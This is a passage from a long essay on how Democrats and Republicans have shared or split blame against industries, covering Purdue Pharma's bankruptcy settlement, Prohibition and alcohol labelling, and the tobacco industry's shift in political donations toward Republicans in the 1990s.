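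In June 2024 the Supreme Court sided with the Justice Department by five votes to four. It held that a bankruptcy court may not cancel claims against people who have not filed for bankruptcy unless the claimants consent. In effect, the ruling went further than the SACKLER Act would have, because it protects the claims of private victims as well as those of governments.

The justices did not divide by ideology. Neil Gorsuch, a conservative, wrote the majority opinion, joined by the conservatives Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett and the liberal Ketanji Brown Jackson. Brett Kavanaugh dissented, along with the conservative John Roberts and the liberals Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. Kavanaugh argued that the decision would deprive victims of money they had been counting on. The attorneys general had faced much the same choice in 2019, between a certain payment and the chance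 to hold the family to account, but the justices, who had no party line to follow and were interpreting a statute, divided differently. Their split does not show that a shared villain can overcome partisan division, because the case depended on the bankruptcy code and not on whether the Sacklers had behaved badly.

Purdue and its creditors then negotiated a new plan. The Sacklers will pay up to $7 billion over 15 years, more than twice their 2019 offer, and creditors who accept a smaller payment can keep their right to sue the family. Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal* reports that over 99% of the creditors who voted, from every state and territory, were in favour. A bankruptcy judge approved the plan in November 2025. The partisan split of 2019 had disappeared, and the Democrats who refused the first offer were arguably right that it was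 too low. But the delay meant that communities waited years for the money, and legal and professional fees passed $1 billion.

Politicians from both parties took credit. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025) presents the settlement as an achievement of Letitia James, a Democrat. The Washington Examiner's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve after judge approves sentence* (2026) reported that Todd Blanche, President Trump's acting attorney general, called Purdue's criminal sentence a "prime example" of the Justice Department's work to redress past wrongs. Despite agreeing about Purdue, the two sides still treated each other as enemies. In October 2025 the Justice Department obtained an indictment of James for mortgage fraud, which a judge soon dismissed.

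Judge Madeline Cox Arleo sentenced Purdue on April 28, 2026, after listening to victims for about five hours. Many of them asked her to reject the deal. She accepted it but criticised prosecutors for not charging any individuals, and said it was not lost on her that "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence". The original agreement included $8.3 billion in fines and other penalties, but the government had agreed to collect only $225 million so that more would go to the other claimants. Individual victims can expect about $8,000 to $16,000. Pleus told the judge that she expected nothing, because she could not find 23-year-old records of her son's prescription.

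The plan took effect soon afterwards, and the Sacklers made a first payment of $1.5 billion. Purdue's business passed to a new company, Knoa Pharma, whose task is to help fight the opioid crisis. An independent foundation owns Knoa, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, an announcement by Purdue's law firm, Davis Polk. In October 2026 Richard Sackler and his wife failed to stop the sale of their mansion in Greenwich, Connecticut, which will help pay for the settlement (Colliander, 2026, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*).

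### From pills to fentanyl

By the time the Sacklers testified, their product was no longer the main cause of overdose deaths. Miller said at the 2020 hearing that people first misused prescription opioids, then turned to heroin, and then to fentanyl from abroad. In 2021 about two-thirds of the roughly 107,000 Americans who died of overdoses had taken synthetic opioids, mostly illegal fentanyl.

Republicans increasingly blamed fentanyl on Mexican cartels, Chinese suppliers and the border, as members of the committee did in June 2021. In 2025 President Trump cited fentanyl as a reason for tariffs on Mexico, Canada and China, and his administration designated several cartels as terrorist organisations. Democrats were more likely to extend the blame from Purdue to the rest of the pharmaceutical industry. In a Senate speech, Dick Durbin said there was "one clear culprit, the pharmaceutical industry"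 for the record number of deaths in 2020 (*Dick Durbin Senate Floor Speech on Opioid Crisis, Sackler Family Transcript*, 2021).

Beliefs about fentanyl also differed by party. In an NPR/Ipsos poll from August 2022, 39% of Americans but 60% of Republicans believed that migrants crossing the border illegally smuggled in most of the fentanyl. American citizens make up the large majority of people convicted of trafficking it. The question was about smuggling, not blame, so the result cannot show that Republicans had forgiven Purdue. A person can believe without contradiction that the Sacklers started the epidemic and that cartels have kept it going.

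Most Republican politicians seem to have ended up in that position. They paid more attention to the cartels, but prominent Republicans did not begin to defend the Sacklers, and in 2026 Blanche was still taking credit for punishing Purdue. The change in focus matters more for remedies, because people who mainly blame a corporation will probably want lawsuits and stricter regulation, while those who think first of cartels will want border controls and longer sentences. Even on remedies, the parties did not divide completely. In 2025 the Senate voted 84 to 16 for a law that permanently placed chemical relatives of fentanyl in the most restricted class of drugs, although some Democrats objected to its mandatory prison terms.

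### An unusually easy target

One can fairly object that Purdue proves little, because hardly any company is so easy to condemn. One family owned it, so no pension funds or ordinary shareholders stood to lose. It had pleaded guilty to crimes twice, and grieving parents could point to prescriptions that named its product. By the time of the hearing, the company was bankrupt and the family had offered to give it up.

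Purdue's earlier history supports the objection that bipartisan agreement against a company may be a result of its downfall more than a cause of it. The company once had influential help. In 2002 it hired Rudolph Giuliani, the Republican former mayor of New York, to represent it. Congress held its angriest hearing 13 years after the first guilty plea, when members risked nothing by attacking the company.

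Accusations against the wider industry met more resistance. Hunter's critics on the right thought he was scapegoating drug companies, including Johnson & Johnson, which sold many products besides opioids. DeSaulnier told the House committee that as a California state senator he had proposed giving the state's justice department real-time information on suspicious prescriptions. Drug companies fought the bill, and he could not get it out of the health committee, even though Democrats controlled the legislature and colleagues had promised him their votes. The industry evidently had support in both parties when a proposal threatened all opioid sellers, not only the Sacklers.

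Purdue is still useful as an upper limit on what blame can achieve. If Democrats and Republicans could not agree on a law against the Sacklers, blame alone is unlikely to produce one against a company with more employees, more customers and better lawyers.

### The four questions

Democrats and Republicans made largely the same accusation, that Purdue had lied about addiction and the Sacklers had profited from the lie. The grievances they didn't share, such as Gary Palmer's complaint about the Affordable Care Act, gave Purdue little to exploit.

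Democrats and Republicans both wanted treatment and compensation, but Democrats were usually more willing to wait for a larger payment and to change bankruptcy law to get it. Money eventually resolved the disagreement over waiting, and a court resolved the one over bankruptcy law without action by Congress.

The 2018 law and the final settlement both had support from all sides. The attorneys general split almost perfectly by party over settlement terms in 2019, but that split had ended by 2025. The evidence on voters is thinner. It suggests that voters came to see fentanyl differently, but it does not suggest that Republicans took Purdue's side, and nothing in the case indicates that affective polarization fell.

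Purdue's donations to the attorneys general associations favoured Republicans by about three to one, and its best-connected advocate was a Republican. The company was therefore already aligned with Republicans before the split of 2019. But the advocates offered the Sacklers cheaper settlement terms without defending their conduct, so Republican leaders never told their voters that supporting Purdue was part of being a Republican.

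## The alcohol industry, from the saloon to the warning label

The alcohol trade was the country's fifth-largest industry when Congress voted to abolish it in 1917, while Purdue was a single company, already bankrupt when Congress turned against it. House Democrats and Republicans supported the alcohol ban at almost exactly the same rate. No other American campaign against an industry has led both parties to agree on such a drastic remedy. But within 15 years, the Democratic Party was campaigning for repeal. Reformers who targeted the revived industry in the 1980s again had allies on the right and the left, but they won only a small warning label.

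### From the drinker to the saloon

For much of the nineteenth century, temperance reformers tried to persuade drinkers to stop. Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011) describes how later reformers sought laws instead because they were disappointed with persuasion. The Anti-Saloon League, which the clergyman Howard Hyde Russell founded in Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893, targeted the places that sold alcohol.

Saloons were easy to dislike. Brewers such as Pabst and Anheuser-Busch competed so hard for outlets that many towns had one saloon for every 150 or 200 people, according to Ohio State University. Saloonkeepers struggled to make a profit with so many rivals. They served free, salty lunches to make customers thirsty, tried to attract young men, and made extra money from gambling and prostitution.

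The League could therefore blame drunkenness on the way the industry made its money. A cartoon reproduced in Ohio State University's *Dry Propaganda* shows a well-fed saloonkeeper named John Dough with a large jewel on his finger. The League's central message was that the trade wanted more people to drink and existing drinkers to drink more. In this account, the drinker is closer to a victim than a villain. The Home and State, a dry newspaper in Dallas, insisted in *The Battle With the Bottle* (1913) that the League "makes no personal war on men", although it would shoot right through any man who shielded the saloons.

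### A bloc that ignored party

Older temperance groups had taken on too many causes. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union also campaigned for government ownership of utilities, and the Prohibition Party had positions on forests and the post office. The Anti-Saloon League wanted only to abolish alcohol, and it ran no candidates of its own. It supported any politician who voted dry, whatever his party and even if he drank, and opposed any who voted wet.

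Wayne Wheeler, the League's chief strategist, told the journalist Lincoln Steffens that he worked as the party bosses did, "with minorities". A tenth of voters can't carry a referendum on alcohol by themselves, but if they vote on that issue alone, they can decide an election between two candidates who have 45% each. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler*, the League used this method in Ohio to defeat 70 sitting legislators from both parties, nearly half the legislature.

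In 1905 the League campaigned against the Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who had insisted on changes to a bill that let local voters ban saloons. Herrick had won two years earlier by the largest plurality in the state's history. The League held more than 300 rallies against him. Wheeler obtained a confidential letter in which the Brewers' Association urged its members to help Herrick quietly, and he sent thousands of photographed copies to churches on the Sunday before the election. Herrick lost to a Democrat who supported temperance, while every other Republican on the statewide ticket won.

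Many Ohio Republicans had evidently punished one politician without leaving their party. Publicising the brewers' support seems to have hurt the candidate they favoured, probably because so many Republican churchgoers already opposed the saloon. The shopping experiments might suggest that the publicity would instead have rallied Republicans to the brewers. The League never asked Republicans to think better of Democrats, and its method did not require affective polarization to fall.

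### What each ally held against the trade

Evangelical clergy supported Prohibition because of their faith, and their churches gave the League money and an audience. Progressive reformers such as Jane Addams, who worked with poor families in Chicago, were more concerned about what drunkenness did to the urban poor. Saloons were also centres of machine politics in many cities. The historian Andrew Sinclair (2010) explains in *Putting together the Dry coalition* that campaigners for clean government, less drinking and women's rights could agree because they regarded the saloon vote as "the enemy of all reform". In an account reproduced in Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage*, suffragists accused the liquor trade of dominating American politics for a generation, largely out of sight.

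Populists disliked monopolies, and a few large firms dominated brewing and distilling. Western Populists also wanted a federal income tax, which the Anti-Saloon League helped them win. Before 1913, liquor taxes had supplied as much as 40% of federal revenue, so the income tax removed the main practical argument against a national ban.

Employers hoped that sober workers would have fewer accidents and produce more. The Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, opposed liquor because it believed capitalists used it to keep workers in a stupor. The two sides could hardly have agreed on a common programme, but the League did not need them to. Prison reformers later managed with similarly little coordination.

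Nativists, who wanted to protect the country from immigrants' influence, associated the saloon with foreigners in the cities. The Ku Klux Klan shared their hostility. In the South, white supremacists supported Prohibition because they feared Black men who drank and voted, although some African-American leaders supported it too. Nativists objected to the customers at least as much as to the companies, and their hostility later did the coalition great harm.

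### The votes in Congress

The League's strength in Congress became clear in 1913, when the House voted 246 to 95 to override President Taft's veto of a bill against bringing alcohol into dry states. In December 1914 the House voted 197 to 190 for a Prohibition amendment, short of the two-thirds it needed. A newspaper report from the time, *Resolution to Submit a Constitutional Amendment Defeated*, counted 114 Democrats and 67 Republicans among the supporters. The floor leaders of both parties, Oscar Underwood and James Mann, "fought shoulder to shoulder" against the amendment.

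Party leaders were therefore united in signaling opposition to the amendment, but a majority of those voting supported it. The clearer division was between small towns and cities. Nearly two-thirds of the members who voted yes lived in towns with fewer than 10,000 people. Before the 1916 elections, the League spent more than $50 million in 2010 dollars in a single year, and the new Congress had enough votes to pass the amendment.

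The Senate approved the Eighteenth Amendment on August 1, 1917, and the House passed a revised version on December 17. The Senate accepted the changes the next day by 47 votes to 8. The main votes divided by party as follows:

| Vote | Democrats, for–against | Republicans, for–against |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, August 1, 1917 | 36–12 (75% for) | 29–8 (78% for) |
| House, December 17, 1917 | 141–64 (69% for) | 137–62 (69% for) |

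The House vote was 282 to 128, including a few members of smaller parties. The numbers of supporters used here come from UPI (1917). Fascinating Politics' *How They Voted* (2025) counts one fewer Democrat and one more Republican in favour, which does not change the percentages. A dispatch in The Commoner's *Prohibition Amendment Submitted to States* described the parties as "dividing almost evenly".

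Issue polarization in Congress was thus close to zero on a measure that would destroy a major industry. The votes do not prove that blaming the saloon persuaded the 69% of each party who voted for it. Some members probably feared the League more than they hated brewers, because the League had made it dangerous for politicians of either party to vote against Prohibition. The villain frame helped the League recruit angry voters, who put pressure on Congress by voting as a bloc.

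### Brewers as the enemy within

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, many of the largest brewers were German immigrants or their descendants. Prohibitionists called beer "the Kaiser's brew". According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Go Dry?* (2019), the head of the League claimed that "alien enemies" partly owned a number of breweries. John Strange, a dry politician in Wisconsin, called Pabst, Schlitz, Blatz and Miller the worst of America's German enemies. The League also argued, more practically, that grain should feed people instead of going into alcohol. Congress banned the use of grain for distilling in August 1917 and restricted the production of beer and wine.

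The Senate then investigated the National German-American Alliance, a civic group that had worked hard against Prohibition. Hearings that began in September 1918 revealed that most of its funds came from brewers, and that beer money had secretly helped to buy major newspapers in several cities. Wheeler had instigated and planned the inquiry. He was delighted by the newspaper coverage, and told a colleague that the League did not want his role known "at present". *From Temperance to Wheelerism* reports that he also secretly started an investigation of the United States Brewers' Association.

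The brewers had hidden their political spending, and voters had good reason to object. But secretly paying people to oppose Prohibition was not the same as working for Germany, and the Anti-Saloon League benefited from confusing the two. It invited people to side with patriotic Americans, a group that many German Americans could see did not include them.

*Humanities* considers it unlikely that Prohibition would have succeeded without the war. The vote in Congress is weak evidence for this, because voters had elected that Congress five months before the United States entered the war. Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* describes Prohibition as already popular. The war may have mattered more for ratification by the states. Fourteen states had ratified the amendment before the hearings opened, and the other 22 it needed followed in less than four months. This speed is not clear evidence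 that the hearings changed minds, because most state legislatures met in January of odd-numbered years and many had their first chance to vote in January 1919.

### How the coalition came apart

The amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them. Many people took this to mean spirits, but the Volstead Act of 1919, which enforced the amendment, also covered beer and wine. Its severity surprised many supporters of Prohibition. The coalition had agreed that the saloon was bad, but its members did not necessarily all want to stop a labourer from having a beer with dinner.

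James Walker, a future mayor of New York, put that objection in class terms. He described Prohibition as a campaign "to take a glass of beer away from the workingman" while rich people kept cellars full of wine. This framing also had villains, the drys. The saloonkeeper was a less useful enemy after the law had closed his business. Drinkers dealt with bootleggers and federal agents instead, and opponents of the law could now blame it for organised crime.

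The League had also insulted Catholics, Jews and recent immigrants, a large part of the electorate, who felt that Prohibitionists had singled them out. Some League leaders had openly disparaged Catholics. These groups were gaining influence in the Democratic Party in northern cities. In 1928 the party nominated Al Smith, the Catholic governor of New York, who opposed Prohibition, to run against Herbert Hoover, who supported it. Many dry Democrats in the South voted for Hoover.

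In 1932 the Democratic platform called for repeal, while the Republicans proposed a more cautious change that would let states decide but keep some federal control. The Great Depression made repeal more attractive because legal brewing could bring jobs and tax revenue. The income tax, introduced in 1913, had made it possible for the government to give up liquor revenue under Prohibition, but now it needed that money again.

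Even then, the split was far from complete. In December 1932, when a House majority first supported legalising beer with 3.2% alcohol, Time counted 133 Democrats and 96 Republicans in favour. A Republican senator, John Blaine of Wisconsin, sponsored the amendment that repealed Prohibition. It passed the House in February 1933 by 289 votes to 121, nearly the reverse of the 1917 vote. The parties' leaders had divided more clearly than their members, which fits Karol's observation that Prohibition continued to divide each party.

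About 15 years passed between the override of Taft's veto and Smith's nomination. Unity produced a constitutional amendment but did not last long enough to protect it. People whom the campaign had treated as part of the problem gained influence in the Democratic Party, and its leaders adopted their cause. The rival mechanism fits poorly, because brewers did not first buy the party's protection and then bring its voters along, and the wealthy businessmen who campaigned for repeal worked through a nonpartisan association. A shared villain can therefore become a partisan issue without the industry aligning with a party, if the accusation spreads from a company to its customers.

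### The warning label of 1988

After repeal, the alcohol industry again had employees and political friends across the country. Strom Thurmond, a conservative Republican from South Carolina, proposed a federal health warning for alcohol in 1967, but producers resisted it for two decades. By 1988 his main partner in the House was John Conyers, a Michigan Democrat on the party's left. Al Gore, then a Democratic senator from Tennessee, chaired the subcommittee that considered the bill. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer advocacy group, campaigned for it alongside the National Council on Alcoholism and churches that opposed drinking.

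These allies accused producers of leaving customers ignorant of health risks. In a 1985 survey, only 57% of Americans had heard of fetal alcohol syndrome, the birth defects that drinking in pregnancy can cause. The bill required five rotating warnings, which covered pregnancy, driving, addiction, mixing alcohol with drugs, and the risk of high blood pressure, liver disease and cancer. At a hearing in August 1988, the Reagan administration asked Congress to wait for another study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Urged to Adopt Alcohol Warnings*. Industry representatives stayed away, and Gore accused them of choosing "to duck this hearing".

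*Alcohol Labeling* (Bray, 1989) traces the warning label's final wording to one of several private meetings that senators arranged with producers. The five rotating warnings became a single label about pregnancy and driving, which added only that alcohol "may cause health problems". Keller and Heckman, a law firm, describes the removal of the rotating warnings as a compromise that helped the bill pass. The Senate Commerce Committee attached the label to a large anti-drug bill, and it became law with little public debate.

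Susan Galbraith of the National Council on Alcoholism thought producers had given way because they feared lawsuits. Candace Thorp of Seattle was suing the maker of Jim Beam bourbon over her son's disabilities. A company that has printed a warning can argue that the customer knew the risk, a defence tobacco companies already used. Conyers turned against the measure he had promoted because he did not want to give producers immunity in return for such a vague warning. The law also prevented states from requiring their own health warnings on containers, an early example of preemption in this kind of dispute.

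So the left and the right agreed on the accusation but not on how to hold the industry responsible. Thurmond wanted to inform consumers, while Conyers also wanted injured people to be able to sue. The industry could accept a version of Thurmond's remedy because it might protect producers from the lawsuits Conyers wanted to preserve.

When the government proposed type as small as two millimetres for the warning label, Thurmond warned that tiny labels in obscure places would defeat the law's purpose. Gore also complained that the label was almost impossible to read, according to All About Beer. In 1999 Thurmond was still seeking stricter control of alcohol labels and a higher tax on wine, and Baptist Press quoted a Southern Baptist official who called the industry's product "snake oil".

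The industry's defenders in Congress came from both parties, and its influence was tied more closely to bourbon, wine and beer production than to party. Wendell Ford, a Kentucky Democrat, sat on the Commerce Committee with two Republicans, Pete Wilson of California and Robert Kasten of Wisconsin. All three represented major producing states. Bray reports that the industry gave members of Congress more than $1 million a year in campaign contributions and speaking fees.

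Conservatives also disagreed among themselves. The conservative columnist Charles Krauthammer ridiculed Thorp's lawsuit and argued that manufacturers should not have to anticipate every misuse of a product. Jim Beam's lawyers attacked Thorp's character and won the case in 1989. Thurmond's moral objections to alcohol led him to favour regulation, but a conservative who emphasised personal responsibility could blame the drinker and side with the company.

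### Advertising and drunk driving

In the mid-1980s the Center for Science in the Public Interest organised an earlier and more ambitious campaign, Project SMART (Stop Marketing Alcohol on Radio and Television). Its coalition of consumer, religious and parents' groups wanted broadcasters to drop beer and wine commercials or give equal time to health messages, and collected about a million signatures. Congress held hearings in 1985 but passed no law.

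The proposal threatened broadcasters' income as well as brewers' sales, so broadcasters became a powerful ally of the alcohol industry. Galbraith expected the same problem when she turned from container labels to warnings in printed advertisements. "With advertising, you have to deal with the advertising industry, too," she told Bray. In 1993 Thurmond and Representative Joseph Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, promoted bills that would have required health warnings in alcohol advertising. Those bills also failed, though they again had sponsors from both parties.

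Campaigns against drunk driving criticized the industry less and had more success. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the best-known group, focused on drivers and accepted some money from brewers in its early years. In 1984 Congress passed a law that cut highway funds for states with a drinking age below 21, and every state eventually complied. President Reagan signed the law, although his administration opposed warning labels.

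A brewer could support punishment for drunk drivers without admitting that its beer or its advertising was at fault, which made cooperation easier. Reformers could therefore win votes from both parties without a corporate villain, even for the higher drinking age, a much stricter measure than a warning label. But they probably needed a villain to change how companies sold alcohol, because blaming the driver gave Congress little reason to regulate the seller.

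### The cancer warning and the dietary guidelines

In January 2025 Vivek Murthy, President Biden's surgeon general, issued an advisory that linked alcohol to seven types of cancer. He recommended adding cancer to the warning label, which only Congress could do. One of the five labels that Thurmond and Conyers had proposed 37 years earlier mentioned cancer.

The more heated dispute concerned the federal dietary guidelines, which since 1990 had advised women to have no more than one drink a day and men no more than two. Two groups of researchers reviewed the evidence for the next edition, one for the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine and the other for a federal committee on underage drinking, which the Biden administration had asked to study adults as well. The National Academies found with "moderate certainty" that moderate drinkers had a lower risk of death from all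 causes, although moderate drinking was associated with more breast cancer in women. In January 2025 the federal committee's researchers published a draft in which they reported risks even within the existing limits.

Lawmakers from both parties opposed that second study. In October 2024 Mike Thompson, a California Democrat, and Dan Newhouse, a Washington Republican, led 100 lawmakers in a letter asking the government to suspend it. Both represented wine-growing districts and had co-chaired the Congressional Wine Caucus, as Roll Call's *New alcohol advice emerged from competing forces, Hill pushback* (2026) reports. Some early coverage portrayed the opposition as Republican. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), for example, mentioned pushback from the industry and "some Republican lawmakers".

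The most persistent critic was James Comer, who had called the Sacklers "bad actors" in 2020 and firmly supported Kentucky's bourbon producers. About 25 Democrats signed his July 2024 letter against the study, according to the Consumer Federation of America. The group traced the National Academies review to a provision from Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat. Lobbyists for the brewer Molson Coors and the Distilled Spirits Council, a trade group, had approached lawmakers about her bill. Baldwin's office defended the review as sound science, and the lobbying alone does not show that the review's findings were wrong.

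The Trump administration published the new guidelines on January 7, 2026. They advised people to "consume less alcohol for better overall health" and gave no daily limit for most adults. Mehmet Oz, a senior health official, called alcohol "a social lubricant that brings people together", though he added that ideally people should not drink. The nutrition researcher Marion Nestle called the change "a huge win for the alcohol industry". She pointed out that someone who got drunk three times a week could follow the advice by getting drunk only twice. AASLD, an association of liver specialists, also objected to the lack of limits.

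The industry lobbied extensively, but the exact effect is uncertain. NOTUS found that at least 15 alcohol companies and trade associations had reported lobbying on the guidelines, and noted that the new edition omitted earlier warnings about cancer and heart disease. From the left, Jacobin's *“Drink Up!” Say New US Dietary Guidelines* (2026) blamed the alcohol lobby. An executive at the Distilled Spirits Council said she knew of no industry group that had asked for the limits to be removed. Both accounts could be accurate, since companies may have lobbied mainly to prevent stricter limits.

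Thompson welcomed the new advice, while Comer published a report accusing the Biden administration of breaking the law by commissioning the rival study. The researchers released that study independently in June 2026. They concluded that risks rise with just one drink a day and recommended that adults who drink have no more than that. Robert Vincent, the former official who had led the project, said someone had asked him "to kill the study" while he worked in the Trump administration. The health department denied ignoring the study, according to ABC News' *US guidelines didn't feature drinking risks found in gov't commissioned study* (2026).

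Alcohol advice could yet become a partisan issue, because a Republican administration had now left out the findings of research that a Democratic one commissioned. The support from Thompson and other Democrats makes that less likely. The populist right also did not treat alcohol producers as it treated some other companies. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had built much of his following by blaming food and drug companies for illness, and the same guidelines told Americans to avoid highly processed food. Meanwhile, the share of American adults who drank had already fallen from 62% in 2023 to 54% in 2025, according to Gallup polls.

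### The four questions

The Anti-Saloon League's allies accused the alcohol industry of very different things, from ruining souls to protecting corrupt politicians, which made the coalition larger. The dangerous accusations were those that also applied to immigrants and Catholics. In the 1980s the left and the right both made a narrower accusation, that producers had hidden health risks. By 2026 this accusation came mainly from public health experts and the left, so the industry was hardly a shared villain any more.

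In both periods, agreement on a remedy depended on details that most voters never saw. Until 1919, the word "intoxicating" hid a disagreement about whether beer counted. Support for a warning label likewise hid a disagreement about lawsuits until the last months of 1988.

Members of both parties in Congress voted for Prohibition in 1917 and for repeal in 1933, even though the party platforms had diverged by then. Reliable opinion polls did not yet exist, so no one can say how far ordinary Democrats and Republicans had moved apart. The 1988 vote on warning labels is weaker evidence, because the labels were part of a larger anti-drug bill. Later disputes divided lawmakers more by what their districts produced than by party.

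Before Prohibition, brewers secretly spent money on newspapers and the German-American Alliance, and the House leaders of both parties opposed Prohibition. Since the 1980s, the industry has again had supporters in both parties. This bipartisan support helped keep alcohol from becoming a partisan issue, but it also made regulation harder because reformers faced opposition in both parties.

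## Tobacco and oil: when the accused industry sides with one party

In 1990 the tobacco industry, like the alcohol industry, had allies in both parties. Its political action committees (PACs), which collect money from executives and employees and pass it to candidates, gave 52% of their $2 million to Republicans that year and 48% to Democrats, according to Multinational Monitor (1992). Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, but Edward Kennedy and Mike Synar, both Democrats, could not get their anti-smoking bills out of committee. One of the industry's harshest critics was a Republican, President George H. W. Bush's health secretary Louis Sullivan, who called its sponsorship of women's tennis "blood money".

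Twelve years later, Republicans were getting 77% of what the PACs gave to candidates. The tobacco industry had moved toward one party, as the rival mechanism predicts. Yet in 2009 Congress put the industry under federal regulation with votes from both parties. Oil companies were already close to the Republicans when campaigners accused Exxon of hiding what it knew about climate change, and that accusation has not spread beyond the left.

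### Where the tobacco money went

Until November 2002, companies could also give unlimited "soft money" to the parties. The table shows the Republican share of both kinds of tobacco money. The last column gives the Republican share of what all corporate PACs gave candidates in the first year of each election cycle, calculated from the Federal Election Commission's *PAC Contributions to Candidates in Non Election Years*.

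| Election cycle | Tobacco PACs to candidates | Tobacco soft money to parties | All corporate PACs to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–88 | – | 92% | – |
| 1989–90 | 52% | – | – |
| 1991–92 | – | 65% (to June 1992) | – |
| 1993–94 | – | – | 45% |
| 1995–96 | – | 84% (first 18 months) | 76% |
| 1997–98 | 72% | 84% | 66% |
| 1999–2000 | 73% | 88% | 66% |
| 2001–02 | 77% | 80% | 63% |
| 2003–04 | 64% (first six months) | banned | 67% |
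| 2005–06 | 78% (part of cycle) | banned | – |

The early soft-money figures come from Public Citizen's *Tobacco Industry's Soft-Money Contributions Up 326 Percent* (1992), and those for 1995–96 come from the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco's '96 Lobbying Tab Is $15 Million* (1996). The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Campaign Contributions By Tobacco Interests* (2003) covers both kinds of money from 1997 to mid-2003, and the same group's *Tobacco Industry Gave More Than $1.1…* supplies the last figure.

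Only the PAC money was ever close to evenly split between the parties. Soft money favoured Republicans throughout, but Democrats were catching up before the worst of the attacks on the industry. Democrats received $38,000 in soft money in 1988 and $731,000 in the first half of 1992 alone. Tobacco companies were evidently still trying to win Democratic support shortly before Bill Clinton became president.

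The shift that followed looks dramatic, but corporate donors in general made a similar one. Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, and their share of corporate PAC money jumped from 45% in 1993 to 76% in 1995. The new majority also put pressure on donors. Larry Makinson of the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks political money, said in Los Angeles Times' *Office Seekers Pull In Record $1.6 Billion* that Republicans "really tried to stop the money going to Democrats", and that it worked. Companies that nobody had accused of anything were changing sides too, so the accusations cannot explain the whole of tobacco's move. (AI companies' political spending needs the same comparison.)

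Tobacco favored Republicans more than most industries did. Other companies' PACs drifted back to giving Republicans about two-thirds of their money, while tobacco PACs gave them a growing share. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, was the largest corporate donor of the 1996 campaign and gave 78% of its $2.7 million to Republicans. AT&T, the second largest, gave 40% to Democrats.

California is a better test because Republicans did not keep power there. *Shifting Allegiances* (Monardi, Balbach and colleagues, 1996) found that the Republican share of tobacco contributions in the state rose from 41% in 1991–92 to 45% and then 56% in the next two cycles. *Turning the Tide* reports that the Republican share of contributions to the legislature reached 81% in 1997–98, even though Democrats controlled both chambers. Companies that only wanted access to whoever was in charge would probably not have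 given so much to Republicans.

### Which came first

The confrontation in Washington began while Democrats still ran Congress. On April 14, 1994, seven tobacco chief executives testified under oath to a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. Each said he believed nicotine was not addictive. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was already investigating whether manufacturers adjusted nicotine levels to keep smokers hooked. Proof that they did could have given the agency grounds to regulate cigarettes as drugs. Its commissioner, David Kessler, was a Bush appointee whom Clinton had kept on.

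Democrats had not yet united against the industry. Clinton's health care plan relied partly on a higher cigarette tax, and two Senate committees proposed adding $1.00 a pack. Tobacco-state Democrats used their leverage to cut that to 45 cents, phased in over five years, before the whole plan collapsed. Philip Morris noted the reduction with evident relief in an internal document quoted in *Impact of tobacco industry and other corporations in the defeat of the 1994 Clinton health care plan*.

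The Republican victory that November removed Waxman from his chairmanship and ended his investigation. Thomas Bliley of Virginia, a former mayor of Richmond, where Philip Morris was a major employer, took over the full committee. He had received more tobacco money than anyone else in Congress. In the first three months of 1995, Philip Morris gave the Republican National Committee $338,000. The company's chairman, Geoffrey Bible, told shareholders that PAC donations would help "forge a political environment favorable to our success for many years to come", according to the Los Angeles Times article *GOP Wins Spell Brighter Days for Tobacco Firms*.

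Clinton announced a plan to regulate cigarettes through the FDA in August 1995 and finalized it a year later. By September 1996, 13 states had sued the industry to recover what they had spent treating smokers. Mississippi's Democratic attorney general, Mike Moore, filed the first of these suits, and the state's Republican governor, Kirk Fordice, went to court to stop him.

Democratic committee chairmen led an attack on the industry, and then Republicans took over. Money surged to Republicans after that, and only then came the main attempt at regulation. This sequence fits the rival mechanism fairly well, except that the industry did not have to persuade anyone, because a party hostile to regulation was coming to power just as the industry needed protection.

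*Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting on Tobacco Policy, 1980–2000* (Wright, 2004) supports this reading. Wright found that members' views on regulation and business explained the industry's success in Congress better than its donations or the number of members from tobacco-growing areas. Donations seemed to matter only for agricultural questions such as price supports. The industry's allies did receive several times as much tobacco money as its critics, as anti-smoking groups have often pointed out, but companies also give to politicians who already agree with them.

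Republican leaders could help the industry without defending cigarettes. In 1995 conservative groups ran advertisements that didn't mention tobacco but accused the FDA of letting patients die while it delayed new medicines. Several of the groups had received tobacco money, including Citizens for a Sound Economy, which received $91,800 from Philip Morris in 1990. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, called FDA commissioner David Kessler "a thug and bully". A Republican voter who followed these cues would have learned to distrust the FDA without necessarily thinking any better of Philip Morris.

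Mother Jones' *Tobacco Strikes Back* (1996), a left-wing investigation hostile to the industry, reported that tobacco companies used their political friends to quiet moral critics, and that the Christian Coalition was particularly cooperative. Religious conservatives might have been natural allies for the reformers, since Southern Baptists had supported warning labels on alcohol.

The 1996 presidential campaign showed the division clearly. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate, promised to fire Kessler. Clinton attacked Dole over tobacco money, although Democrats were taking it too. When asked about this, Clinton said he wanted to highlight "the difference in our policies" (Roanoke Times, 1996). Common Cause, a group that campaigns against money in politics, thought the Democrats should return their tobacco money.

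### The McCain bill and the settlement of 1998

PBS Frontline credits two small-town Mississippi lawyers with the legal strategy that led the tobacco companies to negotiate. In June 1997 the companies agreed with the states to pay $368 billion, take down their billboards and stop using Joe Camel, the cartoon character in Camel advertisements. In return, they wanted limits on future lawsuits, which only Congress could grant.

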